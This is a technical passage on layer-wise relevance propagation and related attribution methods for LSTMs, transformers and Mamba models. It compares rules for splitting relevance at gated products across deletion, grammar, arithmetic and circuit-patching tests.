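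Another objection is that a deletion test is itself a way of assigning importance to words. If the test removes a single word, it does what occlusion does. Ju and colleagues argue that such a test measures how closely a method resembles the test, and they showed this with three methods on a BERT sentiment classifier. The method that works by deleting words scored best when they tested by deletion, and a method that replaces words with plausible alternatives scored best when they tested with such replacements. They then made the third method score best by blanking the words it rated unimportant.

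Arras and colleagues used occlusion as the upper reference point for the scores because they knew it resembled the word-removal test. Occlusion's score is therefore not evidence of its quality. LRP's score is more informative because LRP predicted the effect of removing words almost as well without removing any.

The way a test removes inputs can also favour explanation methods that do not remove anything themselves. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found in *Back to the Baseline* that the ranking of explanation methods for image classifiers changed with what replaced the deleted pixels. They proved that, for linear models, Gradient×Input and occlusion are optimal when inputs are set to zero, while plain gradients are optimal when uniform noise is added. LRP divides a linear score in the same way as Gradient×Input, so the 2017 test, which set embeddings to zero, probably favoured LRP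 over sensitivity analysis. Zeroing should help both signal-take-all and Gradient×Input, so it cannot easily explain why the first scored 97 and the second 66.

Poerner and colleagues report a conflicting result from Marco Ancona and others, in which occlusion and Gradient×Input outperformed LRP in a deletion test on an LSTM for two-class sentiment. However, Ancona's group had used ordinary backpropagation to send relevance through the products. Arras and colleagues reply that this breaks conservation, so the result is weak evidence about LRP with a proper rule for gates.

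### Tests that leave the text intact

Poerner and colleagues at LMU Munich designed two tests that do not involve deleting words. They applied the 2017 rule by treating each gate as a connection weight that changes from word to word.

In the first test, the researchers shuffled sentences from different documents, joined them ten at a time and had a network classify each hybrid. If the network assigns a hybrid to a class, the word with the highest relevance score should come from a document of that class. The researchers used positive and negative Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, and newsgroup posts on twenty topics. For comparison, they also checked the explanations against newsgroup posts in which a person had marked the relevant words.

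In the second test, an LSTM reads the beginning of a sentence, such as "the link provided by the editor above", and predicts whether the next verb will be singular or plural. If it predicts correctly, the most relevant word should be the subject, here *link*. Whether or not the prediction is correct, the most relevant word should at least be a noun of the predicted number.

The table shows how often each method's top word met these conditions on LSTMs, in percent. The gradient norm ranks words in the same order as sensitivity analysis.

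| Method | Yelp hybrids | Newsgroup hybrids | Hand-marked words | Subject of the verb | Matching noun, correct predictions | Matching noun, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal-take-all | 91 | 79 | 74 | 86 | 91 | 52 |
| DeepLIFT | 94 | 78 | 70 | 85 | 90 | 52 |
| Cell decomposition | 92 | 77 | 72 | 86 | 92 | 57 |
| LIMSSE | 93 | 83 | 76 | 67 | 82 | 55 |
| Occlusion, one word | 74 | 60 | 19 | 86 | 89 | 46 |
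| Gradient×Input | 81 | 59 | 14 | 73 | 81 | 46 |
| Gradient norm | 67 | 25 | 7 | 63 | 73 | 19 |
| Random word | 70 | 22 | 6 | 27 | 33 | 12 |

DeepLIFT resembles LRP but explains the difference between the input's score and a blank input's score. Poerner and colleagues handled gates the same way in both methods, and DeepLIFT did about as well as LRP. Cell decomposition follows each word's addition to the memory cell through the later gates. It matched LRP on LSTMs but was less consistent on other recurrent networks. LIMSSE, the researchers' own method, fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on short snippets of the text. It did best on newsgroup posts but poorly at finding subjects, which may be too far from the verb for a snippet to include both.

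The Yelp figures need careful interpretation because, with only two classes, even a random word succeeds 70% of the time. In the grammar test, always choosing the word just before the verb finds the subject in 66% of cases. LRP finds it in 86%, while the gradient norm does slightly worse than the 66% baseline.

The researchers acknowledge that their answer keys are imperfect. A positive review can contain negative sentences, and *few* is a good clue to a plural verb although it is not a noun. They consider the tests sound for comparing methods but would not take the absolute percentages literally. The tests use only the most relevant word, so they do not check whether the other relevances have the right size or sign. They also do not compare the signal-take-all rule with the proportional or half rule.

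### Arithmetic with known answers

With real text nobody knows what the correct relevances are. Arras and colleagues therefore trained LSTMs on a task simple enough to have a known answer. The network reads a sequence of number pairs and must add or subtract two of the numbers. These two stand in one slot of their pair, and all the irrelevant numbers stand in the other slot. A short sequence might be

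$$
(0.7,\,0),\quad (0,\,0.9),\quad (0.6,\,0),\quad (0,\,0.5),\quad (0.8,\,0).
$$

For subtraction, the target output is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. A correct explanation gives a relevance of 0.9 to the second pair, −0.5 to the fourth and zero to the rest.

The researchers used the smallest possible LSTM, with one memory cell and 17 trainable parameters. They trained it on sequences of four to ten pairs and tested it on sequences of 13 or 14. Only about half of the addition runs and a third of the subtraction runs produced an accurate network. For each task, the researchers collected 50 accurate networks and computed relevances on 2,500 test sequences.

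On addition, signal-take-all, Gradient×Input, occlusion and contextual decomposition produced relevances that correlated above 99.9% with the two numbers. The other product rules failed, with correlations between about 1% and 51%. The methods differed more on subtraction, where a correct method should reach a correlation of 100% for the first number and −100% for the second. It should also assign all relevance to those two positions.

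| Method | Correlation with first number (%) | Correlation with second number (%) | Share of relevance on the two numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal-take-all | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
| Gradient×Input | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Occlusion | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Contextual decomposition | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |
| LRP, half | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
| LRP, absolute-value | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1 |
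| LRP, proportional | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |

A network can add two numbers without tracking their order, but to subtract them it must store which came first, and it uses its gates to do this. Arras and colleagues think occlusion fails because the networks were never trained on sequences with one of the two numbers missing. The same objection applies to deleting words. Contextual decomposition replaces the activation functions with linear approximations, which may be inaccurate when gates are almost fully open or closed.

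Signal-take-all was the only method that did well on both the arithmetic and sentiment tests. Gradient×Input matched it on subtraction but fell behind on the movie reviews, while contextual decomposition matched it on the reviews but fell behind on subtraction. Arras and colleagues regard the arithmetic test as a minimum requirement. They consider a method that fails on a single memory cell generally less suitable, but they do not conclude that a method that passes will work on complex tasks.

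*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* also reports that signal-take-all gets worse on the arithmetic tasks when the LSTM has more memory cells. The researchers suspect that a larger network also stores the numbers' values in its gates, where the rule sends no relevance. They say the same can happen in addition if all the numbers are positive, though their own addition task mixed positive and negative numbers. The moneybag experiment failed for a similar reason. The sentiment classifier has 60 memory cells in each reading direction, so the near-perfect correlations from one-cell networks don't indicate how accurate the explanations of its predictions are.

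## The same choice in transformers and state space models

Most language models since 2017 have been transformers, which have no LSTM gates but still multiply pairs of values that both depend on the text. Anyone who applies LRP to them must therefore decide how to divide a product's relevance between the two values. State space models, a newer family that processes text in order as an LSTM does, contain several such products. Researchers have chosen different rules for these products, and no single rule has worked best in every case.

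### Attention weights as gates

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention heads move information between them. For each token, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update the token at position $j$, the head compares that token's query $q_j$ with the key $k_i$ of each token $i$, turns the results into attention weights, and adds up the values $v_i$ in those proportions:

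$$
s_{ji} = \frac{q_j \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad
a_{ji} = \frac{\exp(s_{ji})}{\sum_m \exp(s_{jm})}, \qquad
o_j = \sum_i a_{ji}\, v_i
$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The middle step, the softmax, makes the weights positive and ensures they add up to 1. Each attention weight therefore scales a value by a number between 0 and 1, much as an LSTM gate does.

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) found two places in a transformer where Gradient×Input fails to conserve relevance. One is the attention head, where derivatives also flow back through the attention weights. The other is layer normalization, which subtracts the mean from a set of values and divides them by their standard deviation. Only a fraction $\epsilon/(\epsilon + \mathrm{Var})$ of the total relevance gets through this step, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the values and $\epsilon$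 is a small constant in the network. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, that is about a hundred-thousandth. So little gets through because scaling all the inputs up or down hardly changes the normalized output, which makes the Gradient×Input terms nearly cancel.

Ali and colleagues fix this by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants during the backward pass. The head then becomes an ordinary weighted sum of values, and the usual LRP rule applies. They cite the 2019 work on LSTMs as a precedent. In the 2017 paper's terms, the attention weight is the gate and the value is the signal, which receives all the relevance. In tests on text, images and molecules, their method outperformed existing ones on most tasks.

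The rule has the same limitation as in LSTMs. A token can receive relevance for the content that a head copies from it, but not for its effect on where the head attends. A word that affects the output only through queries and keys would receive none, as the moneybag did in the LSTM experiment.

### Freezing one factor

Programmers can apply these rules without writing a special backward pass. Gradient×Input gives a value $z$ the relevance $R = z \cdot \partial f/\partial z$. For a product $z_j = z_g z_s$, the derivative with respect to the signal is $z_g \cdot \partial f/\partial z_j$, so

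$$
R_s = z_s\, z_g\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = R_j ,
$$

and the same calculation gives $R_g = R_j$. Each factor gets the full relevance of the product, and the total doubles. Two small changes to the network prevent this:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{signal-take-all:}\quad & \hat z_j = \mathrm{const}(z_g)\, z_s\\
\text{half rule:}\quad & \hat z_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\, z_g z_s + \mathrm{const}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\, z_g z_s\right)
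\end{aligned}
$$

The function const returns a number unchanged but stops the software from differentiating it, so it changes the network's derivatives but not its output. Freezing the gate gives $R_s = R_j$ and $R_g = 0$. Freezing half of the product gives each factor half of $R_j$.

An activation function $g(z)$ must similarly be changed to $z \cdot \mathrm{const}(g(z)/z)$ so that relevance passes through it unchanged, but weighted sums can stay as they are. On the two-word LSTM example, Gradient×Input on the altered network gives +2.80 and −0.47, the same values as the explicit rules gave.

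Ali and colleagues proposed this shortcut for attention and normalization. In 2025, Arras and colleagues proved that it reproduces the LRP rules for every type of layer in a transformer, and extended it to the half rule. The shortcut involves no division, so it needs no stabilizer, and it ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a toolbox that computes relevance explicitly.

Someone using the shortcut still has to decide what to freeze in each new architecture. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, try to remove that work by attaching LRP rules to 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of to whole layers. Across 15 architectures, their rules covered 99.92% of 31,465 operations. This coverage makes LRP easier to use, but it is not evidence for any particular way of dividing relevance between the factors of a product.

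### AttnLRP

Reduan Achtibat and colleagues objected in 2024 that treating attention weights as constants leaves out part of what a transformer computes. Their method, AttnLRP, uses the half rule, which sends half of the relevance to the values and half to the attention weights. The attention weights' half then continues through the softmax to the queries and keys.

The softmax needs a rule of its own. If $R_{a_{ji}}$ is the relevance of an attention weight, the score behind that weight receives

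$$
R_{s_{ji}} = s_{ji}\left(R_{a_{ji}} - a_{ji} \sum_m R_{a_{jm}}\right).
$$

Arras and colleagues show that this is Gradient×Input for the softmax. It does not conserve relevance. Suppose a head compares two tokens with scores of 2 and 0, which gives weights of about 0.88 and 0.12, and suppose the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none. The first score then receives 2 × (1 − 0.88), or about 0.24, and the second receives nothing, so about 0.76 of the relevance is lost. One defence of this loss is that a softmax produces non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output behaves like a bias.

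AttnLRP differs from the method with constant attention in how it splits relevance at the product and in passing relevance through the softmax. Comparing the two methods tests both changes together.

### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues compared the methods on a grammar task similar to the one Poerner and colleagues used for LSTMs. They used about 28,500 Wikipedia sentences in which at least one noun of the opposite number comes between the subject and its verb. A language model scores the singular and plural forms of the verb, and each method explains the difference between the two scores. As in the earlier test, a good method should point to the subject.

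The comparison includes ALTI-Logit, a method from 2023 that also holds attention weights constant. It divides the score among the model's layers and traces the attention layers' contributions back to the tokens, but it does not trace relevance back through the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately between the attention layers. The row labelled "gradient" uses the size of the gradient, much as sensitivity analysis does. The table shows the percentage of correct choices by the model for which the subject was among the two most relevant tokens.

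| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA-3.2 1B | LLaMA-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 86.7 | 88.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
| LRP, constant attention | 68.8 | 56.0 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 64.1 | 70.5 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| Gradient | 77.5 | 55.5 | 59.2 | 57.9 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| Gradient×Input | 29.2 | 21.2 | 26.2 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
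| Random relevances | 8.0 | 8.0 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

On GPT-2, both methods with constant attention beat AttnLRP. On LLaMA-3, AttnLRP beats both by a wide margin, and it also beats LRP on BERT. AttnLRP's half rule was nearly useless on the LSTM sentiment classifier, so its success on LLaMA-3 and BERT shows that one cannot assume the LSTM result holds for transformers.

Arras and colleagues could not explain why the model families differ, since their components are mostly similar. LLaMA-3's feed-forward blocks contain a gated product, unlike GPT-2's, so the two LRP variants may also differ there. That would not explain why AttnLRP does better on BERT, which also lacks a gated product.

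The choice of measure matters less than the choice of model, but it can change the order of the best methods. LRP with constant attention did slightly better than ALTI-Logit on both GPT-2 models when measured by the share of positive relevance that falls on the subject. The researchers identified the subjects with an automatic parser, whose occasional mistakes should affect all methods alike.

### Brackets and missing words

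You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, raise a more basic objection to the half rule. Take the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with the values 2, 3 and 4, and give the result, 24, a relevance of 24. A network can compute this product in two orders:

| Order of computation | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_2 = 3$ | $x_3 = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
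| $x_1\,(x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |

In the first row, the half rule gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the bracket, which splits its share equally. In the second row, $x_1$ is outside the bracket, so it gets 12 instead. The explanation therefore depends on how someone wrote the program, even though the function is the same. In both cases, setting any one input to zero changes the output by 24.

The signal-take-all rule avoids this problem if the same input is always the signal. If $x_3$ is the signal, it receives all 24 under either bracketing. But the formula $x_1 x_2 x_3$ doesn't determine which input should be the signal, so the choice needs some other justification, such as the role of gates in an LSTM.

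You and colleagues then checked whether the order matters in a trained network. They built a small attention network without a softmax, so that it could multiply queries, keys and values in either order, and trained it to recognize handwritten digits. AttnLRP's explanations for the two orders had a correlation of 0.79, although the networks had the same weights and computed the same function. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax comes between the two multiplications and fixes their order, so this ambiguity does not arise.

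Their second experiment used ordinary transformers, BERT models trained on movie reviews. They masked one token at a time, recorded the change in the predicted class's score, and compared these changes with the relevances. On sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the correlation was 0.52 with constant attention and 0.22 with AttnLRP. On longer reviews from the film site IMDB, it was 0.26 with constant attention and 0.25 with AttnLRP.

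This result is surprising at first, because masking a token changes the attention weights, and a method that follows those weights back to the queries and keys should predict the effect better. You and colleagues suggest that the softmax rule estimates this change badly. The rule relies on the slope of the softmax at the current scores, which is a poor guide to what happens when a token is removed. Most of the improvement came from the later layers. Holding attention constant in only the last six of BERT's twelve layers raised the correlation on the treebank to 0.55, slightly higher than with all twelve, while holding it constant in only the first six brought the correlation to 0.29.

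Tests that remove many tokens in succession gave mixed results. The researchers removed tokens from most to least relevant, and again in the reverse order, and measured the gap between the two effects. AttnLRP had the larger gap on the treebank, 0.83 against 0.79, but the smaller one on IMDB, 6.36 against 6.75. All these measures depend on masking, so the objections to the word deletion test apply to them too.

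### Two kinds of product in Mamba

State space models bring back the recurrence of the LSTM. The best-known of them, Mamba, updates its state $h_t$ by

$$
h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t ,
$$

where the network computes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the current input. The first equation has the same form as the LSTM's memory cell, with $A_t$ in the place of the forget gate and $B_t$ in that of the input gate. Each Mamba block then multiplies the result $y_t$ by a further value, the output gate, which it also computes from the input.

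In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) freeze $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$, which amounts to the 2017 choice, but use the half rule at the output gate. To test each decision, they removed input features from most to least relevant and in the reverse order, then measured the area between the two curves of the class score. A larger area means a better explanation. They ran the test on a language model with movie-review sentences (SST-2) and on an image classifier with ImageNet.

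| Recurrence | Output gate | SST-2 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Half rule | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Frozen | No special rule | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Frozen | Gate frozen | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| Not frozen | Half rule | 0.577 | 0.144 |

Freezing the recurrence made by far the largest difference. Freezing the output gate, however, was worse than leaving the derivatives alone, even though leaving them alone doubles the relevance. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not test the opposite choice, freezing $y_t$ and giving all the relevance to the gate, because it would cut off the path that carries information from distant tokens.

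The likely reason is the form of the gate. Mamba's output gate is a SiLU, $u \cdot \mathrm{sigm}(u)$, where $u$ is a linear function of the input. It is about 2.86 at $u = 3$ and −0.27 at $u = -1$, so unlike an LSTM's sigmoid gates, it can amplify the other factor or reverse its sign. The gate can therefore carry content of its own, which would be missing from the explanation if the gate were frozen.

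The Taylor argument for the signal-take-all rule also fails here, because a SiLU, unlike a sigmoid, can be zero (at $u = 0$). With the reference point there and $y_t$ fixed, the same steps assign all the relevance to the gate. Neither factor is more clearly the signal, so an equal split is a reasonable compromise.

The range of the gate cannot be the full explanation, though. Mamba computes $B_t$ and $C_t$ by linear functions, so they can also be large or negative, and freezing them still helped. The experiment compared freezing the recurrence with ordinary derivatives but not with the half rule, which might also do well there.

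### Circuit discovery

Researchers also use these rules to find circuits, small sets of components inside a language model that produce a particular behaviour. The standard test, activation patching, replaces one component's output with its value on a different prompt and records how the model's answer changes. This needs a separate run for every component, whereas attribution patching estimates all the changes at once by multiplying the difference in each component's output by a derivative.

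In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) keep this procedure but take the derivative from a network altered according to LRP rules. They call this relevance patching. They compared its estimates with real activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts such as "Tom and Anna went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", where the model should continue with *Anna*. For the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Large, the correlation rose from 0.006 with the original procedure to 0.956 with relevance patching.

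The GPT-2 result involves neither of the rules for products, because GPT-2 has no gated feed-forward blocks and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not freeze attention weights in any model. The gain must come from the rules for normalization and activation functions. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied the half rule to the gated blocks of Qwen2 and Gemma 2, where the correlation rose from 0.717 to 0.981 in the smaller Qwen2 model, from 0.471 to 0.622 in the larger one, and from 0.910 to 0.952 in Gemma 2. They also applied the normalization and activation rules to those models, so the half rule's share of the improvement is unknown.

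Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used a version of relevance patching that includes the 2017 choice. It freezes the attention weights and halves the relevance in gated feed-forward blocks. They extracted circuits for six tasks from five models and asked whether the same parts recur across examples, and whether a circuit matters more for its own task than for others.

When circuits were built from whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, a typical example shared 78.4% of its circuit with the common circuit for the task, but disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 5.4 percentage points more than disabling another task's. When circuits were built from single neurons, the shared portion fell to 4.5% and the difference in accuracy rose to 26.8 points.

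A gradient-based method that averages derivatives over several steps between two prompts led to the same broad conclusion but picked out different parts. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and blocks overlapped by only 0.23 on average, where 1 means identical. Li and Subramani did not vary the rules for products, so their results do not show how much of this disagreement comes from frozen attention or halved gates.
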